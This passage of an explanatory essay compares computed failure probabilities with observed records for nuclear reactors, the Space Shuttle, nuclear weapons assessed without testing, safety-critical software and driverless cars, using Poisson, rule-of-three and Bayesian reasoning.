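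### The accident record

Wheatley and colleagues count five core damage accidents at commercial power stations: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) explains that they exclude experimental and military reactors, along with accidents that melted less than 1 per cent of a core. One such accident, at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969, melted 50 kilograms of fuel out of more than 100 tonnes.

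Other analysts have used different criteria for what counts as an accident. Siu and colleagues list several estimates published after Fukushima. One counts 11 accidents and gives a frequency of 1 in 1,250 reactor-years, while another counts three and gives 1 in 5,000, from almost the same operating experience.

One of those estimates, from 2012, used a total of 15,400 reactor-years. More than 400 reactors have been in service in most years since then, so the total at the end of 2026 is roughly 21,000. Five accidents in 21,000 reactor-years is one per 4,200 reactor-years, and three is one per 7,000. The Poisson distribution, used earlier for spare parts, gives the chance of at least this many accidents if a computed frequency had been right for the average reactor over the whole period.

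| | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected accidents | 2.1 | 1.05 | 0.21 |
| Chance of five or more (Fukushima as three) | 6% | 1 in 220 | 1 in 350,000 |
| Chance of three or more (Fukushima as one) | 35% | 9% | 1 in 760 |

The record is compatible with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 and practically rules out 1 in 100,000 as a historical average. The figure of 1 in 350,000 overstates the case because it assumes that accidents are independent, whereas a single tsunami caused all three at Fukushima. Counting Fukushima once is therefore fairer, although it slightly favours the models. If some accidents damage several reactors, the expected number of separate accidents must be lower than the expected number of damaged cores.

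People also dispute whether Chernobyl belongs in the count. If it is left out and Fukushima is still counted as one accident, the chance of the remaining record rises to about 2 per cent, assuming an accident frequency of 1 in 100,000. The record is then still surprising, but it is no longer overwhelming evidence against that frequency.

The US record alone is much less conclusive, with one core damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years. If the true frequency were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one accident in that time would be 17 per cent. Siu and colleagues calculate that the record is compatible with any frequency from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250 per reactor-year.

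Proske, an engineer who has made similar comparisons for bridges, dams and tunnels, reaches a more favourable conclusion. Proske (2023), in *Development of Safety in Structural Standards*, gives median frequencies for nuclear plants of 2.04 per 100,000 reactor-years computed and 2.31 observed. Proske (2019), in *Comparison of Frequencies and Probabilities of Failure in Engineering Sciences*, acknowledges that the models are partly incomplete but suggests that their errors cancel out.

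The agreement is less impressive than it looks. An observed frequency of 2.31 per 100,000 reactor-years would mean about half an accident in the whole history of commercial nuclear power, so it can't be the number of accidents divided by the number of reactor-years. A median can fall far below an average when a few cases account for most of the accidents. Estimating how many accidents to expect worldwide requires the average.

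### Can a worldwide average describe one plant?

NRC staff reply to such comparisons that a worldwide average gives little information about any particular plant. Dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as alike and unchanged over the decades. But plants differ in their cooling systems, backup generators and exposure to floods and earthquakes, and they have changed over time, partly in response to accidents and risk assessments. Apostolakis, a former NRC commissioner who started the project that Siu and colleagues completed, concludes that worldwide statistics have little value for regulatory decisions.

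This is right for a single plant. An owner who has raised the backup generators above flood level should not have to use the same accident frequency as one who hasn't. But differences between plants can't explain a mismatch between the computed figures as a group and the accident record. If each plant's figure is correct, the figures add up to the correct expected number of accidents, however different the plants are. So the comparison with history is fair if it uses figures for the plants as they were at the time.

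The Reactor Safety Study estimated that a fleet of 100 reactors would have about one accident in 200 years, or 1 in 20,000 reactor-years. According to Wheatley and colleagues, a later NRC analysis of near-accidents put the frequency between 1969 and 1979 at about 1 in 430 reactor-years, 46 times higher. The Study's figure was incomplete because it gave no quantitative estimates for earthquakes or for fires inside the plant. Still, the gap suggests that early reactors were much more dangerous than the Study indicated.

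Siu and colleagues also say that risk assessments do not predict the future, but only describe what analysts currently know about possible accidents. Yet they use the computed frequencies to put the chance of a core damage accident somewhere in the United States at about 5 per cent over ten years, if nothing changed. That is a forecast, although a hard one to check. Ten years without an accident would be the likeliest outcome even if the true frequency were ten times higher, since the chance of none would still be 61 per cent. (What a long run without failures can establish is a question for a later section.)

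### Missing hazards and doubtful inputs

The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group critical of the industry's safety record, calls the calculations unrealistic, partly because they consider only damage to the reactor core, although used fuel in storage pools is also a serious hazard. This omission matters for judging the total danger from a plant, but it cannot explain why more cores were damaged than computed.

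Omissions that affect the core itself are more relevant, and nobody can prove that a list of accident sequences is complete. The Reactor Safety Study gave only a cursory analysis of a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, and detailed fire models came later. Analysts concentrated on reactors at full power until a French study found that the risk during shutdown could be comparable. Computed frequencies still typically exclude sabotage and ageing. Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's models had not captured 30 per cent of the significant near-accidents in the United States between 2000 and 2010.

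There is less evidence that the failure rates of individual parts are too optimistic. NRC studies found that the rates used in US assessments were generally consistent with operating records. Early analysts sometimes had to estimate the frequency of initiating events by judgement, and those estimates turned out to be too high. The inputs are therefore better than those in the electronics handbook, probably because analysts keep updating them with data from the same kinds of equipment in the same kinds of plant. Any large error is more likely to come from common-cause failures or from accident sequences missing from the assessment.

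Published uncertainty ranges for computed accident frequencies mostly reflect uncertainty about the input values. In older full-scope studies, the upper end of the range was usually about ten times the lower end or more. The true uncertainty is larger, by an amount that cannot be calculated from the model, because the ranges leave out doubts about the model's structure and about accidents that nobody thought to include.

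*Revised Comparison of Tunnel Collapse Frequencies and Tunnel Failure Probabilities* (2021) notes that some researchers, including Raju, believe that computed core damage frequencies are systematically too low. It objects that no firm evidence supports any particular cause. This is a fair objection to proposed explanations, but people can observe a discrepancy without knowing its cause.

### Turning near-accidents into a frequency

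Five accidents are too few to show much about any one country or decade, but there have been hundreds of near-accidents. Analysts call an event a precursor if it could have led to core damage had more things gone wrong. Babst (2016), in *Lessons learned on probabilistic methodology for precursor analyses*, traces the first systematic analyses of precursors to the United States.

The analyst treats the failures that happened as certain in a risk model, then computes the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. Suppose the plant in the earlier example loses its grid connection and one pump fails to start, but the other works. If the pumps are independent, the chance of core damage was 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001. If 10 per cent of failures have a common cause, the second pump fails in about 11 per cent of the cases where the first does, and the chance of core damage was about 0.011.

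Adding up these chances gives an expected number of accidents:

core damage frequency ≈ sum of conditional core damage probabilities / reactor-years

Twenty events like this one in 10,000 reactor-years would add up to 0.22 expected accidents, or about one per 45,000 reactor-years. If the model assumed that the pumps fail independently, the same 20 events would give one per 500,000. A precursor estimate therefore uses real events but still depends on the model's assumptions about what could have happened next.

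Wheatley and colleagues applied this method to four groups of countries.

| Region | Without the major accidents | Including them |
|---|---|---|
| United States, full history | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 2,100 |
| United States since 1980 | 1 in 17,000 | No major accident |
| Northern and western Europe, Canada | 1 in 9,100 | No major accident |
| Japan, South Korea and India | 1 in 7,100 | 1 in 740 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 1,100 |

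The US frequency since 1980 is close to the average of 1 in 20,000 from the plants' own models, which is the best evidence that the computed figures for current US plants are roughly right on average. Wheatley and colleagues also found that the US frequency fell by a factor of about 100 after Three Mile Island, and they attribute the fall to the changes that followed the accident.

This evidence isn't independent, however, because the conditional probabilities come from the same kind of model. If the model underestimates common causes, both figures will be too low. For events outside the United States, Wheatley and colleagues had to convert official severity scores into probabilities, and they describe the results as very imprecise. An event that caused no actual harm can score no higher than 3 out of 7, even if a major accident was narrowly avoided.

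The Asian figures show how much a shared cause can matter. At a rate of 1 in 7,100 reactor-years, the expected number of core damage accidents in those countries' 2,800 reactor-years would have been 0.4. One accident would have been unremarkable, but the tsunami damaged three cores. It also flooded parts of Fukushima Daini, a nearby four-reactor plant, where one external power line survived and the operators avoided core damage.

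### Finding weak points

The NRC relies on more than the absolute figure. Its staff also value risk assessments for showing which failures contribute most, and the method has a good record of doing this. The Reactor Safety Study found that a small pipe break could be more important than a large one, contrary to the usual view at the time. It also drew attention to human error and common-cause failures. Later studies identified the loss of all electrical power as a major risk, decades before it happened at Fukushima.

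Proske, in *Safety Targets for Probabilistic Safety Analysis for Swiss Nuclear Power Plants*, describes a similar case at Beznau. The first full assessment of the plant, in 1983, gave a high core damage frequency. The owners then strengthened cable trays, electrical cabinets and masonry walls against earthquakes and added another set of direct-current equipment. The model could guide these changes without an exact frequency, as long as it was right that the walls and cabinets were among the plant's weaknesses.

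Regulators also use the model to compare a plant before and after a proposed change. The NRC regards an increase in core damage frequency of less than one in a million reactor-years as small. Many errors affect both calculations equally and cancel out, but an error in the part of the model that the change affects will not. For example, if the NRC lets an owner take one of two pumps out of service for longer, the computed increase depends directly on how often the pumps fail together.

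### The Space Shuttle

Space Shuttle flights provided a quicker test of two estimates that differed by a factor of 1,000. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of Challenger, reported that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose only one.

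Feynman had reason to doubt this even without the accident. Each Shuttle used two solid-fuel rockets, and of nearly 2,900 earlier rockets of that type, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. He thought careful selection and inspection of parts might reduce the failure rate for a mature rocket to just under 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, a rate of about 1 loss in 68 flights. It lost Challenger on the 25th flight and Columbia on the 113th, in 2003.

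| | Engineers: 1 in 100 | Managers: 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses in 135 flights | 1.35 | 0.00135 |
| Chance of two or more | 39% | 1 in 1.1 million |

The engineers' estimate fits the record as a whole, but the risk changed over the programme. As the programme was ending, Hamlin and colleagues at NASA recalculated the risk at different stages, using the agency's then-current risk model and three decades of flight experience. They put it at about 1 in 10 for the early flights and about 1 in 90 by the end. If they are right, the engineers' estimate understated the risk of the early flights by a factor of ten.

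The early losses alone cannot confirm that. If the risk of loss was 1 in 10 per flight, NASA would have expected to lose 2.5 Shuttles in the first 25 flights, and the chance of losing no more than one was 27 per cent. If the risk was 1 in 100, the chance of losing at least one was 22 per cent. The single loss is about equally compatible with both estimates, so support for the higher one comes from the model and from what engineers later learned about the vehicle.

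Much of what was learned about the Shuttle's risk came from its accidents. Hamlin and colleagues found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes, and that it fell in steps after major events and redesigns. A smooth reliability growth curve, like the one the Army uses for equipment under test, would have shown more improvement over those early flights than there was.

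## How is nuclear weapon reliability judged without nuclear tests?

The United States last exploded a nuclear device on 23 September 1992 and has kept to a moratorium since. The people who assess its nuclear weapons must still report every year on whether the weapons would work. Without explosive tests, they cannot build up a record to check their estimates against, as NASA eventually could with 135 Shuttle flights.

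The National Research Council's *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review*, part of a 2009 evaluation, describes the annual assessment. Staff at three laboratories assess each type of warhead. Los Alamos and Livermore cover the parts that produce the nuclear explosion, and Sandia covers other components, such as the firing systems. The laboratories send their conclusions to the Secretary of Energy, with an opinion on whether the country needs to resume nuclear tests. A separate group, which includes retired weapon designers, reviews the analysis for the head of US Strategic Command, who reports to the Secretary of Defense. The two secretaries then write to the President.

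Staff take apart weapons sampled from the stockpile, investigate any defects, test non-nuclear components and measure how weapon materials behave. They also simulate the explosion on supercomputers and compare the results with data from past nuclear tests. Sandia can test some of its components hundreds of times. The explosive package is much harder to assess. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), some parts of it can be tested only in a nuclear explosion, and designers set up only a few of the 1,000 or so past tests to measure the uncertainty about a particular part.

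### Margins and uncertainties

Since 2001, Los Alamos and Livermore have organised this evidence with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). Experts list the quantities that must stay within a certain range for each stage of the explosion to set off the next. They estimate how far each quantity is from the point of failure, and how wrong that estimate could be.

Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005) explain the idea with a petrol engine in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, written for JASON, a panel of independent scientists that advises the US government. A spark needs a minimum energy to ignite the fuel in a cylinder. Above that threshold the fuel releases almost the same energy however strong the spark is, and below it the fuel does not burn. They call the minimum energy requirement a gate and the sudden drop in energy released a cliff.

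The National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology* defines the terms as follows:

M = best estimate of the quantity − best estimate of the threshold

U = how much lower the quantity might be + how much higher the threshold might be

If M/U is greater than 1, the quantity clears the threshold even if both estimates are as wrong as the analysts think they could be.

In an invented example, a gate needs an input of at least 100 units and the best estimate is that it gets 130, so the margin, M, is 30. The standard deviation of the error is 12 units for the input and 9 for the threshold. Adding them gives an uncertainty, U, of 21. If the errors are independent, both are unlikely to be large and unfavourable at once, so analysts usually combine them as √(12² + 9²), which gives a U of 15. A more cautious analyst might use two standard deviations instead of one.

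| How the analyst calculates U | U | M/U |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation, errors independent | 15 | 2.0 |
| One standard deviation, errors added | 21 | 1.4 |
| Two standard deviations, errors independent | 30 | 1.0 |
| Two standard deviations, errors added | 42 | 0.7 |

The device and the evidence are the same in every row, but the gate passes comfortably in the first and fails in the last.

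The laboratories had not settled these choices. The National Research Council found no agreement on whether U meant one standard deviation or two. GAO found that Livermore and Los Alamos combined uncertainties differently, and Livermore officials acknowledged that their method had limited scientific support. In the 2003 paper that introduced QMU, the two laboratories said that the margin must "significantly" exceed the uncertainty, but they did not define the word. M also has two definitions. Eardley and colleagues subtract U from M before dividing by U, which lowers every ratio by 1, so a gate passes if its ratio is above 0.

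### Why the ratio is not a probability

To turn M/U into a probability, an analyst has to assume how the errors are distributed and whether they occur together. The table shows the chance that the invented gate fails under four assumptions, with its margin of 30 and with a margin of 90.

| Assumption about the errors | Margin of 30 | Margin of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 9 are absolute limits | 0 | 0 |
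| Normal distributions, independent | 2.3% | 1 in a billion |
| Normal distributions, both errors always unfavourable together | 7.7% | 1 in 110,000 |
| Long-tailed (Lorentzian) distribution | 8.5% | 2.9% |

The long-tailed distribution has the same middle 68 per cent as the independent normal errors, so the two would look much alike in a small sample. But with long tails, tripling the margin only reduces the chance of failure to about a third of its previous value. Eardley and colleagues informally describe a long tail as the chance that something is "broken". They add that the laboratories have too little data on nuclear components to determine the distributions, so they estimate them from simulations and expert judgement.

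A weapon also has to pass every gate. If ten gates each had a 2.3 per cent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be 21 per cent if the gates failed independently, but 2.3 per cent if the same error decided all ten. The calculated chance excludes any failure mode missing from the list, however likely that failure is.

The same probability of failure can describe two different situations, which the National Research Council illustrates with an invented example. In one, loosely controlled manufacturing causes one device in ten to fail. In the other, all the devices are practically identical, and doubt about their material properties leaves a 10 per cent chance that none of them works. Using two devices raises the chance of at least one success to 99 per cent in the first situation but leaves it at 90 per cent in the second. For the same reason, backup pumps in a reactor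 do little against common-cause failures.

The science council of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the laboratories, reported in 2004 that it had seen no evidence of a method, even in principle, for calculating the overall probability that an explosive package would work. Laboratory officials told GAO that they did not attempt this. Instead, they checked separately for each critical factor that the margin exceeded the uncertainty. NNSA added that extra margin in one area generally cannot make up for a shortage in another. That is a good argument against averaging the ratios of margin to uncertainty, but it doesn't help a commander who needs to know what share of the warheads would work.

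### What the reviewers concluded

Eardley and colleagues judged QMU highly promising but unfinished. For most of the failure modes they were shown, M/U was between 2 and 10. One component had an unsatisfactory ratio, so the laboratory changed the design, which slightly reduced the ratio elsewhere. A weak point like this can be found without calculating a probability. Eardley and colleagues advised caution in comparing ratios between different weapons. The National Research Council considered the ratio most useful for following one weapon over time, for example to decide when to replace an ageing bottle of gas.

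The JASON panel also proposed a crude check on the experts. From informal conversations with laboratory staff, they guessed that about 24 of nearly 1,200 past tests had surprised their planners, either by missing the expected yield or by producing a nuclear yield when nobody expected one. That is 2 per cent, or 2.4 per cent with the more usual count of about 1,000 tests. The same method, applied to the record of space launches, might have put the risk of losing a Shuttle at 10 per cent, which is several times too high but much closer than the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000.

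Eardley and colleagues thought that 2 per cent was probably too high for the stockpile, because its weapons had received more testing and analysis than earlier ones and because some tests had deliberately explored uncertain designs. But the experts who worked during nuclear testing were predicting how new devices would behave and regularly found out whether they were right, while their successors have to judge old devices without that feedback. The 2 per cent figure also rests on a guess at the number of surprises, and the panel suggested that an outside historian go through the records and publish a proper count.

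In 2009 the National Research Council called QMU "sound and valuable" but found serious gaps in the simulations behind it, which left out some physical processes and represented others crudely. For processes that nobody understood in enough detail, the laboratories used four adjustable parameters, or "knobs", which they set to match the old nuclear tests. The committee said these knobs represented the largest gap in scientific understanding of the explosion. It also saw circularity in the laboratories' uncertainty estimates, because they used the same imperfect programs to calculate how much input errors would matter.

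The method also covered less than NNSA's account suggested. NNSA told GAO that the laboratories had applied QMU to every weapon's annual assessment in 2005. According to the National Research Council, the 2007 assessment explicitly applied it to only one measure for each warhead, whether the first stage would release enough energy to drive the second. A Sandia manager told the Council's committee that quantifying uncertainty was a goal not yet reached.

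GAO mainly criticised the management of the work. NNSA had reported that QMU was 10 per cent complete by the end of fiscal year 2004, but its officials could not show how they had measured this. GAO wanted the laboratories to agree on a technical approach. NNSA accepted this, but replied that QMU was already working and that scientists trust a result more when different teams reach it by different methods. This is a reasonable defence of having two design laboratories, but it is weaker for errors that both might share, because both depend on the same sparse record of tests.

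The National Research Council concluded that outsiders could review the weapons laboratories' approach but not repeat the analysis, because most of the necessary expertise was inside the weapons programme. It recommended that the laboratories review each other's work.

### How long does plutonium last?

Scientists can directly test how plutonium ages, which is one input to these assessments. The pit, the plutonium core of a weapon's first stage, slowly changes as the plutonium decays and the radiation damages the metal. The laboratories may not explode an old pit to see whether it works, but they can compare new plutonium with old plutonium and with artificially aged samples.

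JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) defines a pit's lifetime as the point at which ageing causes an unacceptable loss of margin in a given weapon. The lifetime therefore depends on the weapon and the uncertainty as well as the metal. Suppose that ageing reduces the invented gate's margin of 30 by 0.1 units a year, and that the ratio of margin to uncertainty (M/U) must stay above 1. The pit lasts 150 years if U is 15, but only 90 if U is 21. Two laboratories that agreed on every measurement of the plutonium could therefore differ by 60 years on the pit's lifetime because they estimated U differently.

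Pit lifetime estimates also affected budgets. Martz and Schwartz (2003) noted that the minimum lifetime was a key variable in deciding how large a proposed pit factory should be and when to build it. In 2006 the laboratories estimated a minimum lifetime of at least 85 years for most pits, 25 to 40 years longer than earlier estimates. JASON reviewed the work, which combined old test data, laboratory experiments and simulations, and concluded that most pit types had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years. These were lower limits, not predicted ages of failure.

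In a short 2019 letter, JASON again saw no impending problem but urged the government to restart pit production "as expeditiously as possible", Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2020) reported. Stephen Young of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected, in the Federation of American Scientists' *NNSA Moves to Expand Plutonium Pit Production* (2020), that the letter contained no data to support this. JASON's two positions are compatible, because a pit factory takes many years to build and could serve as insurance. But without data, outsiders could not judge how much production capacity was worth building.

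JASON completed the latest assessment of plutonium aging in March 2026. Before 2010, tests on plutonium as old as that in the stockpile had shown no deterioration relevant to performance. Some effects appeared later, and NNSA began a ten-year research plan in 2021. Based on the plan's first five years, JASON concluded that the metal is changing gradually, by amounts that do not call present performance into question. The published summary does not give a new lifetime in years. According to the summary, updated margins and uncertainties for each weapon are expected by fiscal year 2030. NNSA has withheld the full report, according to *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026).

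Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* argues that little if anything has changed since 2006, and notes that existing pits average about 43 years old. This is fair for the conclusion about today's weapons, since 43 years is about half of even the 85-year minimum. But the evidence has changed, because scientists now see effects they did not see in 2006.

Even after measuring the plutonium, scientists need simulations to work out how a changed property would affect an explosion. JASON therefore wants more subcritical experiments, in which plutonium does not reach a self-sustaining chain reaction. It also warns against statistical analyses of historical data that were not collected to detect ageing. NNSA pointed out in 2006 that a weapon with sound plutonium could still fail because of deteriorating explosives, corrosion or an undiscovered defect.

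### Calls to resume testing

In October 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of War to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests warheads, and that later statements by senior officials did not make clear whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or missile flights.

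Officials responsible for the weapons have not asked for explosive tests. In March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US nuclear forces, endorsed the latest certification, which found no need for them, according to Air Force Times' *Commander heading US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests*. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told the Senate in May that the laboratories and Strategic Command had again certified the stockpile as reliable. But he added that the President might have "other reasons" to test, the Russian state news agency TASS reported in *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*.

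Those reasons mostly concern other countries. Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told senators in March that secret Russian and Chinese tests put the United States at an intolerable disadvantage, according to The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*. Russia and China deny carrying out such tests, and some experts have challenged the allegations. DiNanno said the administration had not decided what a testing programme would look like, and he did not rule out underground explosions. The NNSA set off an underground blast in Nevada on 30 September, but it used chemical explosives and was meant to improve the detection of foreign tests (NNSA, 2026). In October, Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* reported that the US government had still not said clearly whether it would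 resume nuclear explosions.

Some experts want tests to check that ageing weapons still work. A test would show whether one device worked, and its data could expose errors in the simulations, but it would help much less in establishing a reliability figure for the stockpile. Eardley and colleagues judged that the record of underground tests was too limited for confident statistical analysis and would remain so even if testing resumed.

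## How much can testing without failures show about a rare failure?

Even a hundred successful nuclear tests in a row would show less about a weapon's reliability than most people might expect. Suppose that each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no failure in n trials is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

The chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials, each with a small failure probability p, falls to 5 per cent when np is almost exactly 3. If n trials have produced no failure, any failure probability above 3/n would have made that result less than 5 per cent likely. Statisticians call 3/n the 95 per cent upper bound, and they call this shortcut the rule of three. After 100 successful explosions, the bound would be 3 per cent. Ten years without core damage in the United States amount to about 1,000 reactor-years, so the bound is one accident in about 330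 reactor-years, which is 60 times the average frequency computed for US plants.

The probability that the true failure rate is below the bound depends on what people had reason to believe before the test as well as on the test result, so it is not necessarily 95 per cent, as people often assume. The rule uses only the fact that nothing failed, whereas extrapolation from the most extreme test results, discussed later, uses how close the system came to failing.

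### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers sometimes need to show far lower failure rates. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites the US requirement for airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The requirement excluded software faults, but passengers need protection from those too.

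By the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion failure-free hours to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one per billion hours. That would take about 340,000 years with a single unit, or 340 years with 1,000 units running at once.

In the same year, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, examined possible ways around this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. One way is to extrapolate from a reliability growth curve. They took a program from an earlier experiment, whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to below 0.001 as programmers removed bugs, and extended the trend to the level needed for flight control, assuming ten inputs a second. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last one alone would take 340,000 years to appear.

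Faster testing helps if the system rarely receives inputs in normal use. Suppose a program receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. A program that just met the target would then fail about once in 16 days of testing, so testers could check whether a program meets it. But a flight-control program receives ten or more inputs a second in normal use, and testers can do little to reduce that rate.

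Littlewood and Strigini explain that reliability grows more slowly over time because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first, leaving faults that rarely cause one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Any correction can also introduce a new fault, and the only direct evidence that it hasn't is another long run without failure.

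They also calculate what to expect after such a run. Start from near-ignorance, treating every constant failure rate λ as equally likely. After t₀ failure-free hours, the weight on each rate is proportional to e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours, e^(−λt), over those weights gives

chance of surviving another t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and a 1 in 11 chance of surviving another 10,000. To have an even chance of surviving a billion hours, it would first need to run for a billion hours without failure.

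Littlewood and Strigini admit that this kind of ignorance is unrealistic. They therefore ask what someone would have to believe before a test to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a program had an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer already put that chance at 46 per cent, so the test raised it by only 4 percentage points.

A developer's record rarely justifies such a strong belief. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable program n times out of n, and we start with no other information, the chance that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After nine successes, that chance is about 91 per cent. Even that figure depends on knowing that the earlier programs were reliable enough, which raises the original problem again.

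Such reliability may still be possible. US telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But it is hard to demonstrate before a system has been in use for a long time. The certification guidance for airliner software at the time set no numerical limit on software errors and relied on good development practice. British nuclear guidelines, by contrast, did not allow anyone to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can check a failure rate that low with 30,000 failure-free demands, and the plant's designers have to provide the rest of the protection by other means.

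### Several versions of one program

Engineers can also have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote. Suppose that each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and that the system fails whenever at least two versions do. If they fail independently,

chance of system failure per input ≈ 3 × (1/1,000,000)² = 3 in a trillion

With one input a second, the system would fail in about one hour out of 93 million. If the versions always failed on the same inputs, voting would not help, and the system would fail in one hour out of 280. As with the reactor pumps, the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that failures are independent.

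Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports a 1984 experiment in which students at two US universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and the experimenters then ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed in the million tests, and the average failure rate across all 27 was 0.07 per cent.

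Their statistics imply that two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 tests if the versions had failed independently. This happened on 1,255 tests, and eight versions failed together on two of them.

Some combinations were much worse. One version from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and a version from California failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3. With a certain third version added, at least two of the three would have been wrong on 325 tests or more, so voting would have been slightly less reliable than using the Virginia version alone. This is an extreme case, and Littlewood and Strigini report that separate versions generally improve reliability, though by much less than they would if their failures were independent.

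Programmers sometimes make the same mistake. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding led to wrong answers in borderline cases. Versions can also fail together without sharing a mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. If 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and every version has a 10 per cent chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the rest, each version fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million, but in this example they fail together on one in 10,000.

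One objection is that students wrote these programs, none of which was much longer than 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson reply that the version written by their most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with the others. They accept that their result may not extend to other programs.

It would be harder to check whether program versions fail independently if each version failed less often. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer who concluded from this that the versions fail independently would compute a failure rate about 300 times too low.

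Programmers have begun to experiment again with writing multiple versions of a program because language models have made this cheap, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Versions from a single model may well share more mistakes than versions from 27 students, so joint failures still need to be measured.

### Starting from a partial belief

A modest test can support a strong claim if the assessor already has good grounds for confidence. But Bayesian statistics normally requires a complete prior probability distribution for the failure rate, and few assessors could justify one. If the test produces no failures, the conclusion can depend heavily on details of the distribution that the assessor more or less made up.

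Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) helped develop an alternative, now called conservative Bayesian inference, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal. The analyst considers every distribution that fits this belief and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after the test.

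If there are no failures, the worst case puts the whole 90 per cent exactly at the goal. It puts the other 10 per cent just above the claimed limit, where a failure-free test is least able to rule it out. With prior confidence θ, goal ε and claimed limit p,

confidence after n failure-free trials = θe^(−nε) / [θe^(−nε) + (1 − θ)e^(−np)]

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this to driverless cars. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate was no higher. The rule of three gives the same figure, as 3 divided by the death rate for human drivers.

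Now suppose that an assessor is already 90 per cent confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, perhaps because a simple and well-verified safety system backs up the main software. The odds are 9 to 1 in favour, and 95 per cent confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Driving without a death must therefore multiply the odds by 19/9, which takes

n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles

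| Prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

Under this method, no amount of driving can support a claim stronger than the engineering goal. A single death would also raise the requirement in the first row from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The increase is this large because the method assumes the worst case, in which cars that meet the goal are almost perfectly safe, so a death would be strong evidence that the tested cars do not meet it.

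The method keeps an assessor from relying on unstated assumptions about the distribution, but its result can still be wrong if the 90 per cent figure is wrong. The assessor still needs to support that figure with evidence from verification, simulation or similar systems.

### Driverless cars on the road

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles. Google's cars had by then covered only about 1.3 million miles in six years. The researchers concluded that developers could not show by test-driving alone, before releasing their cars, that the cars were safe in terms of deaths and injuries.

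Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, accumulated most of its miles by carrying passengers. It had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It would have passed 275 million in early July at the rate of over 4 million miles a week that it gave in an earlier update.

Waymo compares its crash counts with those expected of human drivers over the same distance on surface streets in the same areas. The approximate counts below follow from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

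| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

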